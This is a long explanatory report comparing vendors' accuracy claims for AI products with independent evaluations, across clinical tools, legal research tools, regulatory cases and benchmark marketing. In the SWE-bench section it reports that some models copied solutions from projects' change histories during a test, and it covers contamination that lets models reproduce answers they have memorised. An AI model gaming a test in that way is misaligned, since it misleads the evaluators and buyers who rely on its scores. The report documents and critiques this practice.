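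Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for the first version of its sepsis model. In 2021, Wong, Otles and colleagues tested it on patients at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63. According to the review *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*, the model caught 33% of sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alarms were correct.

The 2026 paper suggests several reasons why Epic's results were better than outsiders'. One is that the model used antibiotic orders as a predictor. A doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection, so a model that raises its score afterwards may look accurate in old records without telling the doctor anything new. Another is that Epic checked the model's predictions against nonclinical labels, such as billing codes, rather than clinical signs of sepsis.

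The model also worked much better in some hospitals than in others. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside tests with AUCs ranging from 0.47 (slightly worse than guessing) to 0.83. Epic's figures may therefore have been right for the hospitals it tested, but other hospitals had no good reason to expect the same results.

In 2022 Epic released a second version that addressed the earlier problems with the method and that hospitals can adjust using their own past data. Epic told Wong and colleagues in an online meeting that the new version's AUC was 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites. They tested it on 227,091 hospital and emergency visits at four US health systems and found AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92, which supports Epic's claim. The new version also did better than the old one at every site.

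The sepsis model still raises many false alarms. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Staff would have to check 21 to 35 alarms for each real case of sepsis within the next 12 hours. The score needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so a hospital cannot safely copy another's setting.

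The 60% figure excludes some patients. The model's scores are unreliable in the first hour unless a blood count is available, so on Epic's advice the researchers excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis in that hour without a blood count. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases. If they are counted as missed, the model caught 42% of cases there.

The alarms may also have affected the results of the test. The researchers counted patients as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics, and an alarm might prompt a doctor to order both. Sepsis rates stayed about the same after the hospitals switched versions, which makes a large distortion less likely. The researchers did not examine whether the model reduced deaths.

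By August 2025, 95 healthcare organizations were using the new version, according to Epic, but more than 100 still used the original.

### Legal research tools

LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, have long dominated American legal research. Both now sell AI tools based on *retrieval-augmented generation*, in which a program searches a database for relevant documents and passes them to a language model along with the user's question. LexisNexis promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Mike Dahn, Westlaw's head of product management, said in a podcast interview that the technique "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero".

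Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested vendors' accuracy claims for legal AI tools with 202 legal questions. They registered the questions publicly beforehand, so they could not keep only the ones the tools got wrong. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support what the answer said. They counted refusals and correct answers without proper citations as incomplete.

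| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinations as a share of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

The last column, calculated from the others, shows that Ask Practical Law AI matched Lexis+ AI's 17% hallucination rate only because it gave so few complete answers. All three tools hallucinated less than GPT-4 did without a legal database, so retrieval seemed to help, but it came nowhere near eliminating hallucinations.

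LexisNexis's promise could still be true in a narrow sense. When the researchers asked Lexis+ AI about notable opinions by Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge, it linked to a real case with an opinion by another judge. A lawyer who checked only that the case existed would have missed the error.

### The vendors' objections

The first version of the paper, released in May 2024, did not cover Westlaw AI-Assisted Research because Thomson Reuters had refused three requests for access. The researchers instead tested the company's Ask Practical Law AI, which searches practical guides written by its lawyers. In a statement published by infoDOCKET, Thomson Reuters objected that this tool was not meant for researching primary law, such as statutes and court decisions. LawNext (2024) pointed out that Dahn's "nearly zero" referred to the Westlaw product, which the researchers had not tested.

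These were reasonable objections. Thomson Reuters then gave the researchers access to the Westlaw tool, and they included it in a revised version of the paper in June. The Westlaw tool gave accurate answers about twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI, but it also hallucinated about twice as often.

Both companies said their own data showed better results. LexisNexis said in Artificial Lawyer's *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle* (2024) that its analysis suggested a much lower hallucination rate. According to Artificial Lawyer's *Thomson Reuters Contradicts Stanford GenAI Study* (2024), Thomson Reuters put the Westlaw tool's accuracy at about 90% in internal tests based on how customers used it.

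Trick questions cannot explain the whole gap between the vendors' accuracy claims and the test results. Customers may well ask easier questions than the researchers did. About 35% of the test questions concerned differences between jurisdictions or changes in the law, and 11% contained a false premise. But the tools were most accurate on the false-premise questions, and they also hallucinated often on general questions like those in bar exams.

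The scoring method probably penalized Westlaw more than Lexis+ AI, because a single false statement made an answer count as a hallucination and Westlaw's answers were longer, averaging 350 words compared with 219. If every 100 words had a 10% chance of containing an error, answers of those lengths would have hallucination rates of 31% and 21%. Length could therefore explain much of the difference between the two products. Even so, a lawyer might prefer the shorter answers because they take less time to check.

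In *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?* (2024), Dahn argued that people should say "errors" instead of "hallucinations", and consider how much harm an error does and whether the answer can still be useful. A lawyer who opens the cited case and finds the mistake may lose only a few minutes. Magesh and colleagues were more worried about subtle errors, such as a real case cited for the opposite of what the court decided, because a lawyer has to read the case closely to notice them.

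### A later test without the market leaders

Vals AI, a company that tests AI systems, published *VLAIR* in October 2025. The study compared three specialist AI products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and ChatGPT with practising lawyers on 200 questions from law firms. Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who or what had produced them. The specialist products scored 78% to 81% for accuracy, and ChatGPT scored 80%. On a broader score that also covered sources and presentation, the AI products received 74% to 78% and the lawyers 69%.

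These results suggest that AI legal research had improved since 2024, but the products, questions and scoring were all different. LexisNexis and Westlaw were absent, so the test does not show whether their tools had become more accurate. Vals AI also lets vendors withdraw before publication. According to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025), at least one major vendor took part and then withheld its results.

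The withdrawal rule may persuade more vendors to take part, but it also lets them decide whether their scores are published, so the products with the worst scores may be missing. Vals AI discloses a customer relationship with at least one participant, but blind grading should limit how much this affects individual scores.

The lawyers' score also needs careful interpretation. The lawyers could use ordinary research databases but not generative AI, and they had two weeks to answer. Artificial Lawyer suggested they might have done better with stronger incentives and a supervising partner to demand more work. Their answers were shorter, which may have lost them points for completeness.

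### Regulators and the reasonable-basis standard

Regulators can act against an accuracy claim without first establishing how accurate the product is. Under US advertising law, a company that makes an objective claim also implies that it has a reasonable basis for it. If the company lacks that basis when it makes the claim, it breaks the law even if the claim later proves true.

In its 1984 policy statement on advertising substantiation, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said that how much evidence a company needs depends on the type of product and claim, the consequences if the claim is false, the benefits if it is true, the cost of obtaining evidence and what experts consider reasonable. A company that refers to a particular kind of proof, such as clinical tests, must have that proof. The advertising industry's own regulator applied similar reasoning to Microsoft's productivity claims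 for Copilot.

In April 2025 the FTC brought a case against Workado, which had advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the FTC, independent testing found 53% accuracy on general-purpose content. An analysis in the Federal Register (2025) describes the allegation that the underlying model had been trained or fine-tuned to classify only academic text, while Workado's users submitted material such as marketing copy. The 98% figure might have been right for student essays but of little use to those users.

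An FTC official said the product "did no better than a coin toss". That comparison is fair only if about half the test texts came from AI. If people had written 90% of them, a tool that labelled every text as human-written would have scored 90%.

The FTC's settlement with Workado prohibits accuracy claims unless the company has competent and reliable evidence for them. CyberScoop reports that Workado must have this evidence whenever it makes or repeats a claim. This matters for AI products because a company may keep an old accuracy figure on its website after replacing the product's model. It is still unclear what kind of test is good enough. Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025) notes that the standards for AI performance claims are still developing and will probably require information about how a company trained and tested its model.

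Texas settled with Pieces Technologies, whose software summarizes patients' conditions for hospital staff, in 2024. Healthcare Dive reports that Pieces claimed a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below one in 100,000. The two limits are equal, so a buyer would need the definitions to know whether the claims differed. The Texas Attorney General concluded that the company's metrics were "likely inaccurate" and might have deceived hospitals.

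Pieces denied wrongdoing and said its figures were accurate. It made no settlement payment, and it told the HIPAA Journal that the five-year agreement could end after as little as one year. An external validation that found a different error rate would therefore be much stronger evidence of a false claim than this case is.

Still, a rate that low is very hard to prove. If Pieces meant one severe error per 100,000 summaries, reviewers would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors to be 95% confident that the true rate was lower. Pieces had produced enough summaries for such a check, more than 5.4 million according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*, but doctors would have needed to compare each sampled summary with the patient's records. The settlement requires Pieces to explain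 its metrics in its advertising or, according to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*, to have an outside auditor substantiate its claims.

### Mammography in Sweden

Stronger tests have also supported some AI products. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers in Sweden randomly assigned about 106,000 women to breast cancer screening with or without AI. Without AI, two radiologists read every scan. In the AI group, a program marked suspicious areas and estimated the risk of cancer, and its estimate determined whether one or two radiologists read the scan. Hall (2026), in *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*, identifies the program as Transpara, made by ScreenPoint Medical.

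Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, report that screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference (*p* = 0.031). Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, so screening with AI did not raise the rate of false alarms. Earlier results from the trial showed that AI reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

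Even with a specificity of 98.5%, most of the women called back did not have cancer. The published rates imply that for every 1,000 women screened, about 8 had cancer, screening with AI found about 6 of them, and about 15 women without cancer were called back for more tests. This is still much better than the sepsis model's record.

The trial mainly checked that AI did not increase *interval cancers*, those diagnosed between screenings. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, according to HealthDay (2026). That is a 12% reduction, but it is based on only about 82 cancers with AI and 93 without. A simple calculation from those counts gives a 95% confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more. ecancer nevertheless reported that AI "reduces the rate of breast cancer diagnosis by 12%" in the years after screening. The trial is good evidence that AI can find more cancers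 at screening with less work for radiologists, but not that it prevents interval cancers.

Public and charitable bodies, including the Swedish Cancer Society, funded the trial. This removes one common source of bias in sponsored medical research, but the random assignment and two years of follow-up made the comparison so informative.

### A clinical assistant in Nairobi

OpenAI funded a promising study of an AI assistant for clinics, and a later trial addressed a harder question about the same tool. Penda Health runs a network of clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a year's internship. Penda built AI Consult, which uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check the officers' notes during a visit. It shows green if it finds no problem, yellow for moderate concerns and a red warning for serious ones.

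*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared clinicians randomly assigned to work with or without AI Consult, across 39,849 visits. Physicians rated the records of a random sample of those visits. Clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%). Diagnostic errors occurred in roughly 29% of visits with the tool and 35% without it, and treatment errors in roughly 49% and 57%.

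OpenAI selected the physicians and took part in the analysis, but the physicians did not know which clinicians had used AI Consult. A bigger problem is that the physicians judged written records, and the tool encouraged clinicians to write more. By the end of the study, the typical note was about 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it. A clinician who described the examination in more detail could therefore get a better rating than one who gave equally good care. Pairs of physicians also agreed only modestly on which visits contained errors.

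The study found no clear benefit to patients. At follow-up, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had the tool were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that chance could easily explain. About 60% of patients gave no answer. The paper reports the lack of a clear benefit in its introduction and limitations, but not in its abstract. The abstract does include the reduction in errors and the clinicians' favourable opinions.

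*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later randomized trial of AI Consult with 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics. The health organization PATH sponsored the trial. Several authors worked for Penda, but none listed an affiliation with OpenAI. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care or suffering harm from a missed diagnosis. Six Kenyan family physicians judged the cases without knowing which group each patient was in.

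Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients with AI Consult and 2.0% without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment probably reversed the direction of the difference because the groups were unevenly spread across clinics. One clinic, for example, had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the other. Neither comparison shows a statistically significant benefit.

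The earlier finding about written records did hold up, as the Kenyan physicians again gave better ratings to the diagnoses, treatment plans and notes of clinicians who had the tool. They also judged about 92% of 1,000 sampled red warnings to be safe and appropriate, and about 4% to be unsafe or inappropriate. But the trial found no clear improvement in antibiotic prescribing or in the management of high blood pressure, where better decisions might have been easier to detect than in the overall rate of treatment failure.

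The effect on patients may have been weak partly because clinicians fully followed the advice in only about a fifth of the sampled cases with red warnings. In the 2025 study, Penda coached clinicians and showed them how their responses to warnings compared with their colleagues'. The trial added no special incentives to use the tool, so it may better show what would happen in ordinary use. Penda also already had regular audits and feedback, so its clinics may have had less room to improve than others.

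The trial was also too small to rule out a modest benefit. Agweyu and colleagues designed it to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%, which would be a very large effect for a tool that only advises clinicians. Their estimate is compatible with a range from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. Detecting modest differences in rarer outcomes, such as hospital admissions and deaths, could take more than 100,000 patients, and the researchers decided not to extend the trial.

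## Benchmark scores used in marketing

When a company releases an AI model, it usually publishes the model's scores on *benchmarks*, standard sets of tasks with a fixed way of marking the answers. Outsiders can repeat many of these tests for little more than the cost of running the model, so the scores ought to be easier to check than most of what vendors publish. But the same model can get very different scores on the same benchmark, depending on how the test is run. In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) point out that people now compare models mainly through press releases and company blog posts rather than peer-reviewed papers. The vendor therefore usually decides how to run the tests and which ones to show.

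### The choices behind a score

One benchmark name can cover several tests. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 99.4% score for GPT-5 "on MATH", which comes from a version called MATH-500. A reader who compares that score with a rival's score on a different version learns little about either model.

Prompts and settings also affect scores. According to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*, the research institute Epoch AI found that one model's score on GPQA Diamond, a test of advanced science questions, varied between 74% and 80% depending on the configuration. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, GPT-5's score moved by up to 11 percentage points with changes only to the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and runs it step by step.

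Vendors don't always make it easy to see whether a model used tools during a test. AI Stats' *Humanity's Last Exam* lists self-reported scores on a test of expert-level questions. It gives Claude Fable 5's score with tools as 64.5%, from a starred row in Anthropic's June 2026 launch table. It gives the older Claude Opus 4.6's score as 53.1%, but doesn't say whether that model used tools. If it didn't, some of the 11-point difference comes from the tools rather than the newer model.

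The computing budget limits how long a model can work on a problem. On Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark, FrontierMath, a model can use up to a million *tokens* (pieces of text) per problem, and has to answer once it reaches 660,000. A vendor that allowed five million might get a higher score from the same model.

The number of attempts can by itself change how models rank. *EarthRecord* (2026), a benchmark about land changes visible from satellites, gave each model three tries at 226 questions. The percentages below come from its published counts.

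| Model | Right at least once in three tries | Average single try | Right all three times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 88.8% | 85.4% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 92.9% | 88.6% | 84.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 93.4% | 86.9% | 81.0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 86.3% | 83.9% | 81.4% |
| DeepSeek Flash | 89.8% | 80.7% | 68.1% |

Claude Sonnet 5.5 comes first of these five in the first column and fourth in the last. The leading models are only a few questions apart, so chance could easily change their order. The gaps are larger for DeepSeek Flash, which beats GPT-6.1 Sol by eight questions if one right answer in three tries is enough, but loses by 30 if all three must be right. A marketing department could also put DeepSeek Flash ahead of every other model in the table by printing its 89.8% beside their single-try averages. Each number would be accurate, and a footnote might explain the difference.

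Mixed comparisons like this are hard to rule out because developers often copy their rivals' scores. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examined 40 technical reports on *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run. Developers reran the rival models under one setup for only eight of the reports, while for 22 they took some or all of the rivals' scores from other reports. Copying may be the only option when a rival's model is not available, but the reader needs to know which scores the developer copied.

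Many published scores also lack the details needed to reproduce them. Reuel and colleagues analysed about 100,000 reported results and found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure lacked at least one basic setting. For results that both a developer and a third party had reported, third parties supplied 16.6% of these details and developers supplied none.

### Repeated private testing and Llama 4

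Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena, ranks models by popular vote. A user types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into scores, and a model that leads another by 20 points should beat it about 53% of the time. Because users keep bringing new prompts, a developer can't simply memorize the answers.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some developers tested many unreleased models on Chatbot Arena and published only the score of the one they released. For January to March 2025, the study identified 27 private variants from Meta, which was about to release its Llama 4 models, and ten from Google. It found none from academic laboratories.

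If Meta's 27 variants had been equally good, and each score had the same normally distributed error, the highest score would on average be about two standard errors above the true one. Picking the best customers from a long list inflates results in the same way. Singh and colleagues tested a small model whose score had a margin of error of about ±21 points. If that was a 95% interval, the standard error was about 11 points, and the best of 27 variants would score about 21 points too high on average through luck alone.

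They also submitted two identical copies of that model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the two scores had overlapping confidence intervals, so the difference was ordinary noise. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer that can keep the higher of two noisy scores still gains from the noise.

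LMArena had a stronger objection to a simulation in which private testing added about 100 points. The gain depended on how much the simulated variants differed, and Singh and colleagues had chosen that amount. Their paper also describes the simulation inconsistently, with a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 from 20 variants in another.

LMArena itself estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes. The top score among 50 equally good variants should be about 2.25 standard errors too high, which implies a standard error of about 5 points. With that standard error, the best of 27 would gain about 10 points. The two sides' figures therefore suggest that luck adds roughly 10 to 20 points, enough to pass several competitors but much less than 100.

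LMArena also argued that the bias fades as new votes arrive. If a model gets 3,000 votes before release and 3,000 afterwards, about half the bias remains. But a vendor advertises its ranking at launch, when the bias is largest. LMArena promised to mark a model's score as "provisional" until it had 2,000 new votes, but only for developers that had tested more than ten models in parallel. A developer that tested ten equally good variants and picked the highest scorer would avoid the label and still expect a gain of about 1.5 standard errors.

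Some of the gain from private testing may be real. Singh and colleagues submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1097 and 1059, and chance is less likely to explain that gap. LMArena says helping developers find their best model is good. The votes help a developer find the version LMArena's users prefer, though that version may not be the best for writing contracts or fixing software.

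The critics recommended publishing every private score, but LMArena refused, saying that it "makes no sense to show scores for pre-release models", according to TechCrunch. The software developer Simon Willison replied that developers could still quietly withdraw their weaker variants, and that the public could have learned from the hidden scores how well each company was doing. Publishing the number of variants tested would be a reasonable compromise, because readers could use it to estimate the gain from luck without seeing the unreleased models' scores.

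Singh and colleagues also had an interest in the outcome, which they disclosed. Many of them worked for Cohere, which submits models to the leaderboard, and they began the study after noticing that one of its models appeared in fewer votes than its competitors. LMArena replied that any developer could test privately, and that Cohere had tested nine unreleased models in 2025, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI. Some of Cohere's tests were experiments for the study.

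The leaderboard also gives developers useful training data, because they can collect the prompts that users send to their models. Singh and colleagues found that increasing LMArena data from none to 70% of a model's training mix raised its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefits on other tasks. LMArena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses an AI judge. The experiment is good evidence that developers can train for this style of question, but weaker evidence of how much that training would raise their scores with human voters.

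In April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick model rose to second place on LMArena, which puzzled users because it seemed worse than models ranked below it. The news report *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* says that the version on the leaderboard differed slightly from the one users could get, and that Meta had "optimized" it for conversation. Private testing therefore doesn't fully explain the ranking, and the score may have been accurate for a model that nobody outside Meta could use. LMArena said it had helped Meta with testing before release, as it had helped many other developers.

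### FrontierMath and its sponsor

Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a set of exceptionally hard mathematics problems, in November 2024. In December, OpenAI reported that its o3 model had solved just over 25% of them, while earlier models had solved less than 2%. The public learned that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark only on the day OpenAI announced the o3 result, according to Fortune (2025).

The extent of OpenAI's access became clear in January 2025, after a contractor for Epoch complained online that mathematicians had contributed problems without knowing about the company's role. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and could see the solutions to all but 50. Epoch could test any company's model and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems.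 It had also needed permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement publicly, though the contract let it tell contributors that the sponsor was an AI company.

The 50 problems with withheld solutions were an important safeguard, but they were not ready when OpenAI announced its score. In its first apology, Epoch described them as something that "enables us to independently verify model capabilities", but in a later statement it said it was still finalizing the set. The forum post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* quotes Epoch as saying it had only a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the problems. Even without training on them, a developer could use the problems to choose between versions of a model or to adjust its prompts.

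OpenAI claimed a score of 25% for o3 in December 2024, but the released version scored about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025 (Gülen, 2025, *OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10”*). OpenAI said that it had tuned the released model for speed, so the two scores probably describe different versions. Customers who saw the 25% score could not buy the model that had achieved it. The gap is not evidence that OpenAI trained on the answers, since a model that had memorized them would probably still have known them after being tuned for speed.

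Epoch promised to tell contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part, and to disclose both publicly. It now states on its benchmark page that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it.

Errors later found in FrontierMath's problems affected every developer's scores, whether a vendor or a neutral tester ran the benchmark. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* records that an AI-assisted review in 2026 led Epoch to correct 135 of the 350 problems and remove 12, or 42% in total. Epoch has since built another benchmark from unsolved mathematical problems whose solutions a computer can check, so no answers exist for a sponsor to see when Epoch creates it.

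### SWE-bench Verified and its replacement

Developers can also train models on test answers without intending to. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 tasks from public software projects. In each task, a model reads a description of a problem and changes the code, and hidden tests check the result. The projects' original fixes are public, and developers often train models on such projects.

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes evidence of contamination. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and its written reasoning on one of them mentioned that the project had added a setting called "edit_only" in a particular later release. The tests for that task required the setting, but the task did not explicitly ask for it.

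OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about every task, for up to 15 turns each. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced original code changes after short hints, and Gemini 3 Flash reproduced a description and fix from little more than the task's ID. This is strong evidence that all three had seen some of the material, but it doesn't show how many points they gained from it, and OpenAI did not estimate that. OpenAI competes with the developers of the other two models, but its finding also discredited its own model's scores.

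Memorized answers especially help a model when the tests are faulty. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that an older model had often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82. Some tests rejected correct solutions for using a different function name from the original. These 82 tasks make up about 16% of the benchmark, so a good programmer who had never seen the answers might score no more than about 84%. According to Digital Applied (2026), Claude Fable 5 led one leaderboard in June 2026 with a reported 95.0%. That score means it failed 25 tasks, so it must have passed at least 57 of the flawed ones. One explanation is that it had memorized the answers, though a strong model may also be good at guessing what a project's maintainers would have written. Of the 100 scores on that leaderboard, 99 were self-reported.

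OpenAI briefly recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation. Some tests rejected correct solutions and others accepted incomplete ones, so scores could be too low or too high. The forum post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes a separate audit of the full set, in which 15% to 24% of the tasks were judged unsolvable.

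The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro for a different reason: some models had copied solutions from the projects' change histories during the test. Keeping the answers out of the training data would not have prevented this. OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write new tasks specifically for testing, which would cost more than collecting them from public projects.

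### What outsiders find when they rerun tests

Vendors' scores on simple question-and-answer tests mostly agree with third-party scores. *How We Built This* describes a March 2026 comparison of developers' and third parties' scores for the same model and benchmark. The developers' scores were only about 0.2 percentage points higher on average. However, the comparison covered just 15 benchmarks with enough data, and large gaps in opposite directions can cancel out in an average.

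An earlier comparison by Epoch AI covered the GPQA Diamond scores of eight developers' leading models from 2023 to 2025. None differed significantly from Epoch's own result, and the largest difference was 2.8 points. The seven scores reported by the developers themselves averaged 1.1 points higher than Epoch's. With standard errors of 2 to 3 points per model, that difference could be due to chance, and the comparison could easily miss a small, consistent exaggeration.

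The gaps are larger when a model has to use tools over many steps.

| Model and benchmark | Developer's score | Outsider's score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2-Flash, GPQA Diamond | 83.7% | 83.5% | 0.2 points |
| GPT-5, GPQA Diamond | 85.7% | 84.5% | 1.2 points |
| GPT-5.1, SWE-bench Verified | 76.3% | 68% | 8.3 points |
| o3, FrontierMath | about 25% | about 10% | about 15 points |

The third row comes from Epoch's February 2026 rerun, as summarized in gu-log's *Epoch AI Re-Ran SWE-bench Verified* (2026), which attributes the gap to the scaffold. Digital Applied reports a 17.3-point gap on SWE-bench Pro between a vendor's score and the score from a standardized test, and that one model's score varied by 5.2 points across three agent programs.

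These gaps don't necessarily mean that the vendor's figure was false. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety reports that it checked its own setup for the benchmark by running GPT-5.4 in Codex, OpenAI's own coding agent, and reproduced OpenAI's reported results. A buyer who plans to use Codex may therefore learn more from OpenAI's score than from a standardized one. Someone who plans to use the model in other software should expect a different result.

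Most scores never get such a check. Reuel and colleagues found that 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs in their data had a result from only one party. When several organizations reported the same measure, their results differed by more than a 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. The average gap of 0.2 points can be consistent with this because that comparison graded pairs by how similar their testing methods were, and because positive and negative gaps can cancel out.

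Repeating a public test also can't show whether a model has memorized it, so private questions are a better check. In April 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro and judged it about eight months behind the leading models. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reports that the model did worse in private testing than DeepSeek's own technical report suggested. A US agency is not a neutral judge of Chinese competitors, but CAISI also partly supported another Chinese developer's claims, finding that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release.

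### Benchmarks made or paid for by sellers

A company that writes a benchmark can choose tasks that suit its product, so a poor result for that product deserves attention. Suppose a vendor's model passes 60% of the tasks in the vendor's own coding test, and a rival's model passes 80%. The vendor has little reason to exaggerate its rival's lead, so the rival's model is probably at least that far ahead on those tasks.

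The comparison could still help the vendor's sales if a run costs $1 with its model and $10 with the rival's, because each passed task would then cost about $1.67 with the vendor's model and $12.50 with the rival's. But the vendor's model fails 40 tasks in every 100 and the rival's only 20, so a buyer also needs to know how much each failure costs. If each failure takes a programmer half an hour at $60 an hour, the total for 100 tasks is $1,300 with the vendor's model and $1,600 with the rival's. At an hour per failure, the vendor's model is more expensive, at $2,500 compared with $2,200.

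Iterate.ai, which sells AI software to businesses, built a benchmark but tested only other companies' models on it. *IB²* (Stenstrom, Vasantharajan and Sathianathan, 2026) tested 11 systems on 128 office tasks involving documents, spreadsheets, charts and databases. GPT-5.6 Sol came first with 88.34 points. This design removed the most obvious temptation, which was for Iterate.ai to favor its own products, but the paper's finding that buyers should judge the whole system rather than the model may still suit the company because it sells systems.

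The benchmark shows how a scoring rule can change a ranking. Stenstrom and colleagues counted a task as failed when the system didn't return a usable answer. Excluding those responses would move GPT-5.6 Luna from fifth place to first. It had often used up its allowed tool calls before finishing, and a business would notice those unfinished tasks.

Stenstrom and colleagues also tested one model, Qwen3.6-27B, through three hosting companies and got scores of 26.12, 62.25 and 68.27. One host rejected requests with more than four images, although some tasks needed 13. Another cut answers off at 32,768 tokens, despite advertising a limit eight times as high. They ran each test only once, so the exact differences are uncertain, but a benchmark table that names only the model would not show the hosts' limits. They withheld the third host's name because its terms prohibit benchmarking.

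Iterate.ai keeps its tasks secret, which protects them from contamination but prevents outsiders from judging whether they are fair. Stenstrom and colleagues do report results that make their benchmark look less useful. Four of its seven parts, including the most expensive one to build, no longer separate the leading systems.

The organizations that run benchmarks and leaderboards also need money, and the companies they rank are obvious customers. OpenAI paid for the original FrontierMath problems and commissioned harder ones. At least one participant in Vals AI's tests of legal products has also been its customer. Contrary Research, which analyses companies for investors, describes how LMArena grew from a project by Berkeley researchers into a company that helps organizations judge models using people's preferences. An operator like this has a conflict of interest if it sells services to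 developers on its leaderboard, because it might hesitate to publish a rule that would annoy its largest customers.

Leaderboard operators can depend on the companies they rank for models as well as money. LMArena needs developers to supply new models, and unreleased ones make its site more interesting to visitors. A leaderboard that published every failed private test might receive fewer models to test. Operators should therefore disclose their income from each company they rank and any special access or testing privileges they give it.

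### High scores and consistency

A single-try score doesn't show how consistently a model answers. In *EarthRecord*, GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek Flash both averaged about 81% on a single try, but Astra was right on all three tries for 77% of the questions, compared with 68% for DeepSeek Flash.

If a model had an 81% chance of answering each question correctly, and its errors were independent, it would answer only 53% of the questions correctly three times in a row. If it always failed the same 19%, that figure would be 81%. Both models fall between these extremes. DeepSeek Flash was right on some tries and wrong on others for 49 questions, compared with 18 for Astra, so a user would find its errors harder to anticipate than Astra's.

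Consistency also depends on the kind of work. The six leading models in *EarthRecord* answered 13.7% of mapping questions correctly on some tries and incorrectly on others, compared with 4.6% of questions they could answer by computing from recorded variables. Requiring three right answers instead of one lowered their scores by 6.8 points on the mapping questions and 2.4 points on the others. A company that wants a model to map land from satellite images could check for inconsistency by running the same images through it several times.

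## Developers' own tests of frontier systems

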